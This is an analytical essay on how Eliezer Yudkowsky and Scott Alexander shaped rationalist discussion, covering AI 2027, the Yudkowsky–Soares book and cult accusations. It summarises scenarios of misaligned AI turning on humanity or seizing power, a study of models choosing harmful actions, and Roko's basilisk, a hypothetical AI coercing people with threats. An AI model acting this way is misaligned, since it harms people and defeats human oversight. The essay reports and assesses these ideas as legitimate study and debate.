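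Yudkowsky's April essay and the new models appeared too close together to separate their effects using LessWrong's own data. Other forums provide a rough comparison, because their users saw the same models. On Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, posts about AI jumped only around ChatGPT's release, according to Gizmodo's *The Moment the AI Hype Cycle Really Kicked In* (2025). *EA EDA* (2024) found that AI safety became the biggest topic on the EA Forum in 2023. If PaLM and DALL-E 2 had been enough by themselves to cause a jump in AI posts, Hacker News should have reacted sooner. LessWrong's readers probably reacted first because Yudkowsky had spent years telling them what such progress would mean, and was now telling them that time was short.

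John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, gave a stronger estimate. Based on occasional conversations with newcomers, he said he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment research between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of "Death With Dignity". But he had only spoken to newcomers who came into contact with him, and ChatGPT, released midway through that period, may also have drawn people in. His impression is good evidence that the essay recruited some people, though not that it recruited most of them.

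After ChatGPT, events had more influence on what people wrote. *From Paperclips to Bombs* examines 884 LessWrong posts on AI risk from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. Based on a reading of a sample, it distinguishes two ways of describing the danger. "Abstract" posts dealt with future superintelligence, such as a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips, while "tangible" posts dealt with the misuse of existing systems, for example to write malware. The study used a computer to score every post by its similarity to 32 typical sentences of each kind, and 40 of the results were checked by hand. Attention moved towards tangible risks after ChatGPT and somewhat further after GPT-4. Most users wrote about both kinds, so the forum had not split between longtime members loyal to Yudkowsky's scenarios and newcomers with other concerns.

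Some readers were unhappy with the surge in AI posts. One lived in a rural area, had no technical background and felt unable to contribute to AI research. This reader had hidden every post with the AI tag and was close to giving up the site because of the anxiety it caused. Another regular reader skipped almost all AI posts because so many repeated old ideas without citing them.

The LessWrong team was uneasy too. One member thought AI might be the most important problem in the world, but worried that people with other interests would leave. Those people had helped create the culture of careful reasoning that, in this member's view, AI researchers needed. The team commissioned posts from CFAR's handbook, made the shorter selection of Yudkowsky's Sequences for newcomers, and from January 2023 gave posts on rationality and world modelling a boost on the front page. These efforts had limited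 success and did not restore the old balance of subjects. Judging by their titles, around 30 of the 50 highest-scoring posts of 2025 were about AI.

### Alexander and AI 2027

Alexander's main role was to explain AI risk to people who would not have read an alignment forum. His essay "Meditations on Moloch" moves from fish farms to superintelligence. In 2015, "AI Researchers on AI Risk" listed experts who took the danger seriously, in answer to the common claim that none did. He also wrote a "Superintelligence FAQ" for beginners. He reached his largest audience on the subject through a project that someone else led.

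*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, is a detailed story of how AI might develop over the following few years. Its named authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. Kokotajlo had written a similar forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Alexander thought it was remarkably accurate, though it had wrongly predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI, left in 2024 after a public dispute, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

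*The AI 2027 Report* (2025), a blog repost of the scenario's introduction, describes a forecast based on existing trends, consultation with experts, Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI and wargames in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. In Alexander's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research itself, so each generation helps to build the next one faster. This "intelligence explosion" takes AI past the human level in mid-2027 and to superintelligence by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race each other and cut corners on safety. An AI with the wrong goals could turn on humanity as early as 2030, while one with the right goals leaves power with a few dozen technology executives and American officials.

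Alexander warned readers that, despite its title, AI 2027 described a faster scenario than the team's central estimate. Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and the others, including Alexander, expected it later. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying.

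Alexander disclaimed credit for the forecast. He had volunteered part-time, mainly to make the text engaging. On a podcast with Kokotajlo, he compared himself to a Hollywood actor who appears beside an aid expert to talk about a famine. The comparison describes agenda-setting well, because the actor helps more people hear the expert's conclusions but doesn't decide what they are. Soon afterwards, in *AI Futures Blogging and AMA*, Alexander said he would probably move most of his writing about AI to the project's blog for a while.

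By the end of 2025 the website had received more than nine million views, and the US vice president had read it. The site's designers estimated that about 100 million people had encountered the scenario through articles, videos and social media. That figure is a guess by people with a stake in the project, but the page views alone far exceed the readership of any LessWrong post.

Rationalists' reactions varied. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had played the wargame and commented on a draft, wrote in *AI 2027*, his post on the podcast, that the forecast's research and supporting detail went far beyond what such forecasts usually offer. But one of the highest-scoring LessWrong posts of 2025 was a long attack on the models behind the forecast's dates.

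Much of the argument about the dates concerned how fast AI's "time horizon" would grow. The evaluation group METR uses this term for the length of the tasks an AI can complete, judged by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon has been doubling at fairly regular intervals, and a forecaster has to decide whether those intervals will stay the same or shrink. If AI can handle one-hour tasks today and the next doubling takes six months, it will handle two-hour tasks in six months. It will then reach four-hour tasks six months later if the interval stays the same, or sooner if it shrinks.

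| Time horizon needed | Doublings | If every doubling takes six months | If each takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 hours | 11 | 5.5 years | 3.4 years |
| About 2 million hours | 21 | 10.5 years | 4.5 years |

If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, n doublings take 6 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months, which is always less than 60. A forecaster who assumes shrinking intervals has therefore ruled out a long wait before considering what AI would have to do. The project later acknowledged much of the problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses", since people disagreed strongly about the shape of the curve and nobody knew what time horizon would be enough. They now preferred extrapolating how much AI speeds up the work of programmers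 at AI companies.

The project has published its revisions in both directions, which makes the forecast unusually easy to check.

| Date | Revision or result |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion is 2028 |
| February 2026 | Progress on measurable predictions ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces human programmers moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
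| July 2026 | A preliminary analysis raises the 65% to about 75% |
| August 2026 | Forecasts become slightly shorter |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 |

The February and July results come from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its transition from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The April revision appeared in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

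The November change was much larger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (roughly 2 to the power of 0.8). That put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only even odds that AI would be able to replace the best researchers before 2029.

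The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also said they had published in a hurry and might have made errors, though probably not ones that would change the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected responses from people who had shortened their own forecasts, but also gave a section to the many sceptics. By then the argument had reached well beyond the rationalists. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported it for Nextgov, a news site for government technology workers.

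If the scenario is roughly right, Yudkowsky and Alexander will look more perceptive, but their influence over the agenda will become harder to measure. As AI gets closer to doing its own research, more people will discuss it without having heard of either man.

### The Time article and the book

In March 2023 Time published an article by Yudkowsky responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He thought the letter asked for too little, and wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, enforced by international agreements. He argued that governments should be willing to use airstrikes to destroy data centres that broke the agreements. Critics took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky was describing enforcement by states, as with treaties on nuclear weapons, though he accepted that this might carry a risk of nuclear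 war.

The Time article helped bring the subject into American politics, and a reporter soon raised it at a White House press briefing. It also marked a change in Yudkowsky's approach. He had once thought people needed the hundreds of essays in the Sequences to prepare them for the argument, but in Time he gave readers the conclusion in a few pages. MIRI likewise put policy and public communication ahead of technical research in 2024.

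*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025. Its argument has four main steps.

1. Engineers grow modern AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they don't understand the result in detail.
2. Training that rewards good performance does not reliably produce the goals its designers had in mind. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought energy-rich food, but their descendants like sweetness so much that they invented sweeteners with no calories.
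3. A superintelligence with goals nobody chose would want resources and have no reason to leave any for people.
4. It would win a conflict with humanity, because it would be better at planning, persuasion and technology.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that governments must stop anyone from building a superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. Much of the argument depends on the claim that the imperfect goals produced by training would leave no room for humans. Many people accept that the goals would be imperfect but doubt that the flaws would be that large. The book answers that very few of the things a mind could want involve keeping people alive and well. That would be decisive if training picked goals at random, but less so if training on human writing and human feedback usually gets close to the intended goals. The dispute is largely about how close it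 gets and whether the result would survive a great increase in intelligence.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed it. The Guardian's reviewer took it seriously. Jacob Aron, in New Scientist, found it very readable but thought the argument fatally flawed, and Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, compared it to a Scientology manual. On LessWrong, Soares's announcement of the book was the fourth-highest-scoring post of 2025, one place below *AI 2027*.

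Both campaigns reached politicians, but it is harder to show that they changed policy. Matt Clifford, who helped organise the British government's 2023 summit on AI safety, recalled that officials and researchers he met in China wanted to discuss much the same risks that a LessWrong post would list. He added that he did not know how much of this was cause and effect. Lina Khan, while she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her "p(doom)", the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe. According to Habryka, the term began in LessWrong comments. By 2026 the AI Futures Project had moved from forecasting to making recommendations. Lifland and colleagues mention a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and a proposal for regulation within the United States.

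### Influence on the AI companies

The best-known tribute to Yudkowsky's influence came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Yudkowsky would not have wanted it. Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to speed up the arrival of AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when few investors took the subject seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

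Altman was partly teasing a critic, but he was in a position to know how OpenAI began, and other facts support him. In 2010 Yudkowsky introduced two of DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, to the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of its first backers. Yudkowsky's ideas also influenced Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which Elon Musk publicly recommended the year before he co-founded OpenAI. In each case someone heard that AI would be enormously powerful and dangerous, and decided that people who understood the danger should build it. Yudkowsky had planned to build a safe AI before anyone else built an unsafe one, so the founders were following his example.

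These companies might have existed without Yudkowsky. Hassabis and Legg wanted to build AGI before they met Thiel, and the hardware and research that made it practical came mostly from people who had never read Yudkowsky. He more clearly influenced when the companies started and how their founders described their purpose.

Some readers also profited from AI. Jonas Vollmer, who worked on *AI 2027*, is a venture capitalist whose firm invested early in Anthropic. Habryka argues that LessWrong noticed important things early, and cites as evidence readers who grew rich by buying shares in Nvidia, which makes AI chips. This is fair evidence, but those readers were also investing in an industry that many of them feared.

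Habryka also claims that ideas from LessWrong have clearly and heavily influenced the leadership of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. He made the claim while asking for donations, and a chief executive can know the arguments well without acting on them. Testimony from the companies' staff is more specific. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, said that a guide to Christiano's research published on the forum was a major factor in his decision to work on that research. Yudkowsky founded the forum, but the influence in this case came through other people's writing.

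Researchers who reject the rationalists' approach also treat it as influential. In *Societal and technological progress* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, argue that much alignment work assumes that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree about ethics. They find this assumption in Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if we "knew more, thought faster", and connect it with Alexander's "mistake theory", the view that political disagreements are mostly errors that better reasoning could correct. They would start instead from the fact that people keep disagreeing, and design AI to fit the customs of different communities, much as courts and traffic laws let strangers live together.

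Leibo and colleagues' criticism fits Yudkowsky's proposal about human wishes better than his views on machines. In the Sequences he argued at length that intelligent minds with different origins would not converge on the same values, and his fable of the pebble-heapers depends on that claim. Still, the criticism is evidence that people inside a leading AI company think they have to argue against Yudkowsky's and Alexander's ideas.

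The warnings may have affected AI systems as well as the people who build them. Language models learn from text on the internet, which includes many stories about AI turning on its makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that such discussion can make models behave as it predicts. To test this, the study used a model to write thousands of questions in which an AI must choose between an acceptable action and a harmful but useful one. Of these, 2,671 were based on writing about AI safety, including the whole of *AI 2027*. The study used *AI 2027* as test material, so it doesn't establish that the scenario itself has made any model worse.

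### Subjects that did not catch on

Several of the two men's other enthusiasms did not spread among rationalists, which suggests that they could not get the movement to discuss whatever they liked. One of these was the part of AI research that Yudkowsky considered most important. In the 2011 interview he said he was working on how an AI could rewrite itself and still trust the result. An obstacle is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only if it can also prove P itself. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, since it would then be able to prove anything, including false statements. An AI that reasoned only by such proofs could not approve a successor that reasoned the same way.

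Yudkowsky planned to study mathematics for at least a year and then solve problems of this kind. MIRI worked on them for years, and some LessWrong users still do. Most alignment researchers accepted his view that the problem was urgent but not his view of where to start, and they now study the language models that companies build.

He had no more success with cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He urged his readers to sign up, and most of them knew the arguments, but only a small minority of respondents to the LessWrong surveys had done so. Signing up takes money and paperwork, so the group could discuss cryonics for years without most members acting on it.

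Alexander's posts about charity drew far fewer readers than his controversial ones. He also tried to encourage opponents to write joint accounts of their disputes, and ran a contest for such essays in 2018 and 2019 before dropping it. He later started a book review contest, where entrants can write alone and don't have to reach agreement with an opponent, and readers have kept entering it.

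## Deference, dissent and the charge of a personality cult

Outsiders often call the rationalist movement a cult, although Yudkowsky could not persuade most of his readers to sign up for cryonics, which one would not expect of a cult leader. Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, calls Yudkowsky the movement's "godfather" and describes the movement as a breeding ground for groups that are cult-like at best. The religious scholar Greg Epstein told the New York Times that, given the billions of dollars at stake, the movement would not have to get much more "cult-y" to count as a cult.

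Spencer Greenberg, who hosts the podcast Clearer Thinking, suspects that people associate five to ten traits with cults and start using the word when a group has three or four. One trait is a set of strongly held beliefs that most people don't share, which he thinks the rationality community obviously has. Another is a charismatic leader whom people look to for wisdom. A LessWrong user thought that two to four of the sociologist Eileen Barker's six criteria applied to the site. But a monastery or an ambitious start-up would also match several traits on such lists, so it is more useful to ask how readers treat the two men than to count traits.

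### Influence, admiration and deference

Three hypothetical readers of Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" illustrate the difference between influence, admiration and deference. Anna thinks the essay is mostly wrong and spends a month writing a rebuttal. Yudkowsky has influenced her, because he determined what she worked on, but she may neither like nor trust him. Ben admires Yudkowsky. He thinks the essay is superb and sends it to his friends, but he still puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. Carla defers to Yudkowsky. She can't follow the technical points, but she raises her estimate from 10% to 90% because he has studied the subject for twenty years and sounds sure.

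A writer's influence is visible in what other people write about and the words they use, and critics show it as much as followers do. Signs of admiration include praise, imitation and a readiness to take the writer's side. Deference is harder to see, and the best signs of it are that people change their minds when the writer announces a conclusion, before hearing the argument, and that their estimates cluster around the writer's.

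Some deference is sensible. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, thinks it reasonable for people who know little about AI, or haven't yet examined the arguments, to defer to those they regard as experts. The difficulty is deciding how much. As a rough model, suppose that a reader averages the two estimates:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own estimate + w × Yudkowsky's estimate

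Here w is the weight the reader gives Yudkowsky, from 0 to 1. If he says 99% and the reader's own estimate is 10%, weighting the two equally gives 54.5%. Carla, who went from 10% to 90%, gave him a weight of about 0.9.

### The charge as an argument

The charge of a personality cult has four premises.

1. Members of the movement hold unusual beliefs.
2. They got those beliefs from Yudkowsky or Alexander.
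3. They hold them because of who the two men are, and not because of the arguments.
4. Members who disagree with the two men pay for it.

Therefore the movement is a cult of personality.

Physics students also believe strange things about space and time, which they learned from one or two lecturers and largely take on trust. Nobody calls the class a cult, partly because a student who finds a mistake in the lecture gets credit for it. The charge therefore depends heavily on whether people suffer for dissenting. Weber similarly wrote that a charismatic leader's followers consider doubters to be at fault.

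Members hold some unusual beliefs. In the 2024 LessWrong census, 5% of respondents had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, and another 25% said they would like to. Fear of AI was just as eccentric in 2009 but is much less so now. The Sequences and HPMOR promoted most of these ideas, but some readers already held them and liked Yudkowsky because he agreed with them.

Yudkowsky anticipated the charge in *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), which he wrote more than a year before he opened LessWrong. His example was an allegation that Wikipedia's top administrators had used a secret mailing list to ban critics, and had banned one productive user on suspicion of being a spy. Yudkowsky argued that this needed no special explanation, because any group with an unusual goal drifts towards cultishness unless its members keep resisting, just as a house warms up in summer if someone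 switches off the air conditioner. He thought that neither a good cause nor the name "rationality" prevents this, and cited Ayn Rand's circle, which had praised reason and still gone "semicultish".

He also thought people should ask how much cultishness a group has and where, instead of "Cultish, yes or no?" In science, for instance, one can check whether journals favor famous authors and whether hiding names from reviewers helps. One reader suggested that a group devoted to rationality would at least have to answer criticism, because it had publicly accepted a standard. Another replied that such a group could redefine "rationality" to exclude the critic's methods.

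The essay shows that Yudkowsky knew about the danger, but by its own reasoning, warning a group does not protect it. An early visitor to MIRI reported that people there were generally expected to have read most of the Sequences, which could look cultish, and joked that at least they had all read the part about cults.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known evidence for the charge is how Yudkowsky, as a moderator, responded to a LessWrong post. On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko posted a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that is otherwise benevolent. It would do a great deal of good, so it would want to exist as early as possible. It couldn't change the past, but people in 2010 might be able to predict how it would behave. If they expected it to punish everyone who had known it might exist and had not helped to build it, they would have a reason to help. Roko argued that it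 might therefore choose to punish such people. The threat couldn't influence anyone who had never heard of the idea, so by this argument they were safe, and reading the post put them in danger. People later called the idea "Roko's basilisk", after the mythical creature that kills with its stare.

The argument relied on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which it matters whether others can predict a choice. Suppose helping costs a person c, the punishment would cost them D, and q is the probability that the AI would carry it out. The threat gives them a reason to help only if:

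q × D > c

If D is enormous, even a tiny q seems to be enough, as in Pascal's wager, where the possibility of hell is supposed to outweigh any doubt about God. But once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources and gain it nothing. It would have a reason to punish only if people in the past could predict its decision in detail and would have given in. Nobody knows enough about a future AI to make that prediction, and if people would ignore the threat anyway, the AI has no reason to make it, so q should be close to zero. LessWrong users also pointed out that it is just as easy to imagine an AI that punishes people for helping the first one.

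Yudkowsky did not think the argument worked. He called Roko an idiot in his reply, deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for five years. He explained his reasons on Reddit in 2014. Roko had mentioned that someone was having nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky didn't want other users to start obsessing over it. He also worried that a variant of the argument might work, and thought nobody should look for one in public. Roko soon wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas".

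The ban drew more attention to the basilisk. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and many people who had never visited LessWrong heard that its members lived in fear of a vengeful computer. The reports of panic were mostly exaggerated. Gwern, a longtime member, said that only a few users seemed to take the idea very seriously, and that outsiders kept explaining this fear to people who didn't have it. The ban also made it hard for members to correct the story on their own forum. Rob Bensinger of MIRI pointed out in 2015 that Roko had meant the scenario as an argument against building such an AI.

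Yudkowsky's motives seem to have been decent, and moderators on many sites remove posts that distress people. But the ban also forced users to defer to him. Because they could not discuss the argument, most of them could accept the ban only by trusting his judgment that it was dangerous. He had authority in Weber's sense, but the ban shows only that he could control what users wrote. More of them would have been frightened if they had deferred to him about the danger itself.

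### How far readers share his certainty

The census is a better test of what members believe. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superhuman AI will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. In the 2024 census, 236 respondents estimated the probability of a global catastrophe of any kind. The median was 30%, a quarter said 10% or less, and another quarter said more than 65%.

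Under the averaging model, a reader who ends up at 30% gave Yudkowsky's 99% a weight of at most about 0.3, and that much only if their own estimate was zero. At least half the respondents therefore gave his figure less than a third of the weight. People don't literally average numbers, and Yudkowsky may still have moved many of them a long way from where they started. But most respondents don't share his certainty, even though people who take the census are more committed than the average user.

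The answers about physics are similar. In the Sequences, Yudkowsky argued at length for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, and presented the matter as settled. Most respondents had read at least half of the Sequences, yet the median respondent gave many-worlds a 50% probability. That is probably higher than a typical group of physicists would give, so he seems to have influenced his readers without convincing them that the matter was settled.

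Specialists have disagreed with him in more detail. Two weeks after "AGI Ruin" appeared, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. Christiano agreed that AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking power from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup, and that governments might respond uselessly. In the comments, he put the risk of losing control in this way at about 20%.

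Several of the disagreements are about whether researchers can learn from their mistakes in time. Christiano accepted the warning in "AGI Ruin" that the first attempt has to succeed, but thought Yudkowsky often treated it as the much stronger claim that researchers can learn nothing useful from experiments beforehand. They can study deception in weaker systems, for example. Christiano also expected AI to speed up safety research well before it became powerful enough to defeat humanity, and pointed out that in most fields checking a solution is far easier than finding one.

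Christiano also disputed Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and evolution. He thought animal breeding was a better comparison, because AI developers can choose which traits to reward. He expected that humans bred for friendliness and obedience would be friendly and obedient, at least up to current human abilities. This supports a more tentative conclusion than Yudkowsky's, though Christiano thought the method might fail with minds far more capable than ours.

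Christiano wrote that he saw no "particular reason to defer to Eliezer at all" about what successful research plans look like. He noted that Yudkowsky had wrongly bet against physicists finding the Higgs boson and had expected advanced AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. He argued that if Yudkowsky's intuitions really had twenty years of evidence behind them, they should produce better predictions than other people's, and he offered to compete with Yudkowsky on any questions Yudkowsky chose.

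On the same day, Garfinkel argued on the EA Forum that Yudkowsky's arguments deserved serious attention but that his confidence, given his record, did not deserve special weight. When he was younger, Yudkowsky had predicted that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction and that his own team could build AGI before 2010. He had also been confident that AI would advance in a sudden local jump without needing much computing power. Garfinkel later conceded that he should have either dropped his claim about how much to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

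In the discussion that followed, one commenter distinguished whether Yudkowsky is an unusually original thinker from whether to trust his probabilities. On this view, deference is most useful for deciding which ideas to examine, because there are too many to examine them all. Yudkowsky would then be a reasonable guide to what to worry about, but a poor guide to how much to worry. His readers' answers in the census fit this view fairly well.

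### What disagreement costs

Publishing his list did not hurt Christiano's standing. The post has a score of 917, more than twice the 442 of "What failure looks like", his well-known 2019 essay. In a later review of the post for LessWrong, one researcher described the field as having two camps, represented by Christiano and Yudkowsky, and placed most safety researchers in industry in Christiano's camp. MIRI itself had published long debates in late 2021 in which Christiano and others argued with Yudkowsky. Alexander's career also counts against the charge. He questioned the value of Yudkowsky's whole project within weeks of LessWrong's opening, and later became one of the site's most popular writers.

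But Christiano was already a leading researcher. A mathematics graduate student commented under Christiano's post that he had privately written a similar list when "AGI Ruin" came out. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" and said that people who disagreed with him should speak up, especially if they thought they had solutions. The student listed his reasons in order of importance. Turning the notes into a post would have taken a lot of work. He was also trying to start a career in AI safety, and feared that readers would dismiss him as a self-important newcomer. He expected someone better known to write a better reply, felt anxious about posting in general, and was angry enough at Yudkowsky that it might have shown.

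Other commenters put more of the blame on Yudkowsky. One told him that he had a blind spot about his position as a community leader, and that if the most respected person on the site writes that everyone else's plans are useless, people stop proposing plans, whatever he meant to achieve. Another thought that users who disagreed with Yudkowsky had to meet a much higher standard to get a hearing. A third said that the site had become more hostile since "Death With Dignity", and that users had copied his condescension. All of them wrote this to him in public, which is some evidence that criticism was possible, but people too intimidated to comment don't appear in the thread.

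In the 2024 census, 36% of respondents said they were very comfortable speaking the truth against social pressure, 50% said somewhat and 14% said not at all. The organiser did not believe these answers, which is reasonable because people who like to think of themselves as independent tend to say that they are. Some former members, who call themselves postrationalists, left because they found the community dogmatic and cult-like.

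Dissent therefore seems to carry little risk for people with a reputation and more for those without one. Many academic fields have the same problem, but Yudkowsky makes it worse when he treats a poor argument as a sign that its author has nothing to contribute.

One exchange under Christiano's post also shows that Yudkowsky is not the only person rationalists defer to. When Christiano mentioned his estimate of 20%, a reader who had guessed it was anywhere from 30% to 90% replied that hearing it was an emotional relief. Christiano had given no argument for the number, so the reader was relieved because it came from him.

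### The groups that went wrong

A handful of small groups in or near the movement have harmed their members, and critics often cite them as proof that its leaders run a cult. In August 2025 the magazine Asterisk published Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an inquiry into how these groups came to do harm. Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, along with others who knew the early community. The interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's friend. These ties gave Brennan unusual access but also a reason to be kind to the wider community.

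Several interviewees thought a cult could be built from ideas in the Sequences. Brennan reads the essays as implying that someone has discovered an art of better thinking, and that whoever learns it can solve their own problems and join a small elite that will shape humanity's future. People who are lonely, ill or out of work have the most reason to want this to be true. Many of them come to the community hoping for a trustworthy authority who will improve them and give them a part in saving the world. They find fairly ordinary people, and some keep looking for such an authority elsewhere.

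According to Brennan, Yudkowsky has not offered to be that authority. He has kept out of community-building, including the first rationalist group house and the organisation that now runs LessWrong. He surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and discourages social isolation. In the groups that went wrong, other people had the power, or nobody did. One of those groups, the Zizians, had broken with the movement's leaders altogether.

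Brennan's cases are more informative side by side, because all of the groups had access to the same essays.

| Group | Who had power | What members spent their time on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benton House, an early group house | No dominant leader described | Learning to program and drive, games, writing | Mostly good |
| Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival | One man | Building the camp, and a shared theory of human motives | Abuse, though members had good experiences when he was away |
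| Leverage Research, a research organisation | No single wrongdoer | A theory of psychology, with some sessions lasting many hours | Some teams abusive, others normal |
| CFAR | Staff | Short tests of techniques on outside volunteers | Some blurred boundaries, but nothing approaching Leverage |

At Black Lotus, the trouble came largely from the leader. If a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader would consult several others. Even if three of them thought he was wrong, he would send the fourth, who agreed with him, to talk to the objector, who would hear only that other people had no complaint.

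Members of Leverage developed a theory of how a person's beliefs and goals fit together, and used it to question each other for hours. Some came to think that harmful mental processes could pass between people through facial expressions. They first called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but later many members took the occult seriously. Eventually even deciding who should collect the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Most members lived, worked and dated within the group, so few outsiders could tell them that this was strange. The teams with practical goals, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better.

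Most of the interviewees insisted that beliefs were the main cause, whereas many academics treat a cult's beliefs as a cover for threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Former members may prefer to blame beliefs because it is more flattering to have followed an argument too far than to have been lonely. But Brennan gives a plausible account of how beliefs could be the cause. Rationalists admire people who act on everything a belief implies and who are willing to break ordinary rules to reach a goal. Someone who does both has given up the customs that would have limited the damage if they were wrong. At Black Lotus, some people became convinced that the leader was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed, so no sacrifice to improve his mood seemed too great.

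Fear of AI can have the same effect. Anna Salamon of CFAR has said that believing AI will either create a utopia or kill everybody already goes part of the way towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. If human extinction is at stake, almost any personal sacrifice looks small. Brennan recommends that rationalists talk about "ethical injunctions", things a person should not do even when there is a very good argument for doing them. The idea was already in the rationalist canon, in a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky with that title, but it had evidently not reached everybody who needed it.

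Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of the groups, described how distrust of experts can lead to obedience. Rationalists learn that mainstream thinking is often wrong and that they should work things out for themselves. Some can't do this well, so they look for somebody who can. "They do outsource their thinking to others," she told Brennan, "but not to the typical authorities." This fits Brennan's suggestion elsewhere that the movement attracts people who already distrust authority and enjoy forbidden knowledge, whether or not it is correct.

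Yudkowsky's writing therefore helps explain who joined these groups and what they talked about, but it can't explain why Benton House turned out well and Black Lotus badly, since people in both had read him. Isolation, constant conversations about one another's feelings and members who couldn't afford to leave explain the difference better. His influence could still have made such groups more common among rationalists than elsewhere, but nobody has counted them. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people but are more interesting to read about.

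### Claiming authority and disclaiming it

Another guest on Clearer Thinking, who studies gurus, says they offer an entire worldview and credit it to their own unique insight. Yudkowsky sometimes sounds like this. Near the end of "AGI Ruin", he complained that after twenty-one years he was still the person writing such a list, which he took to show that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that". He was not only boasting, since he added that he had tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. An EA Forum reader who had noticed this still found the social dynamic cult-like. Christiano denied that only Yudkowsky could write such a list. A report from Christiano's research group had already described at least ten technical difficulties of the same kind, about half of which Yudkowsky's list had left out.

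Alexander writes on as many subjects as Yudkowsky but seldom claims to have more insight than other people. Each of his link collections carries a warning. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For April 2026* (2026), he tells readers that he hasn't checked every item and that commenters usually find two or three that are wrong or misleading, which he promises to correct as he sees them.

Alexander's modesty has not made readers admire him less. Quillette called him a philosopher king and reported that longtime readers rejoiced when he started blogging again. The blog Slow Boring called much of what his supporters said during the dispute with the New York Times overheated, but described Alexander himself as "even-tempered to a fault". Han thought he had become a father figure to other bloggers. Sam Kriss's 2026 essay in Harper's, quoted in Delight Springs' *Rationalists* (2026), calls him one of the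 movement's leading proponents, though this describes his prominence rather than how readers feel about him.

Readers argue with both men. They tend to dispute Yudkowsky's confidence, while they more often correct Alexander on particular facts, though the LessWrong attack on *AI 2027* concerned its forecasting models. When a blogger criticised Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of the book answered at length, but praised parts of the review and noted that the blogger had already admitted some mistakes.

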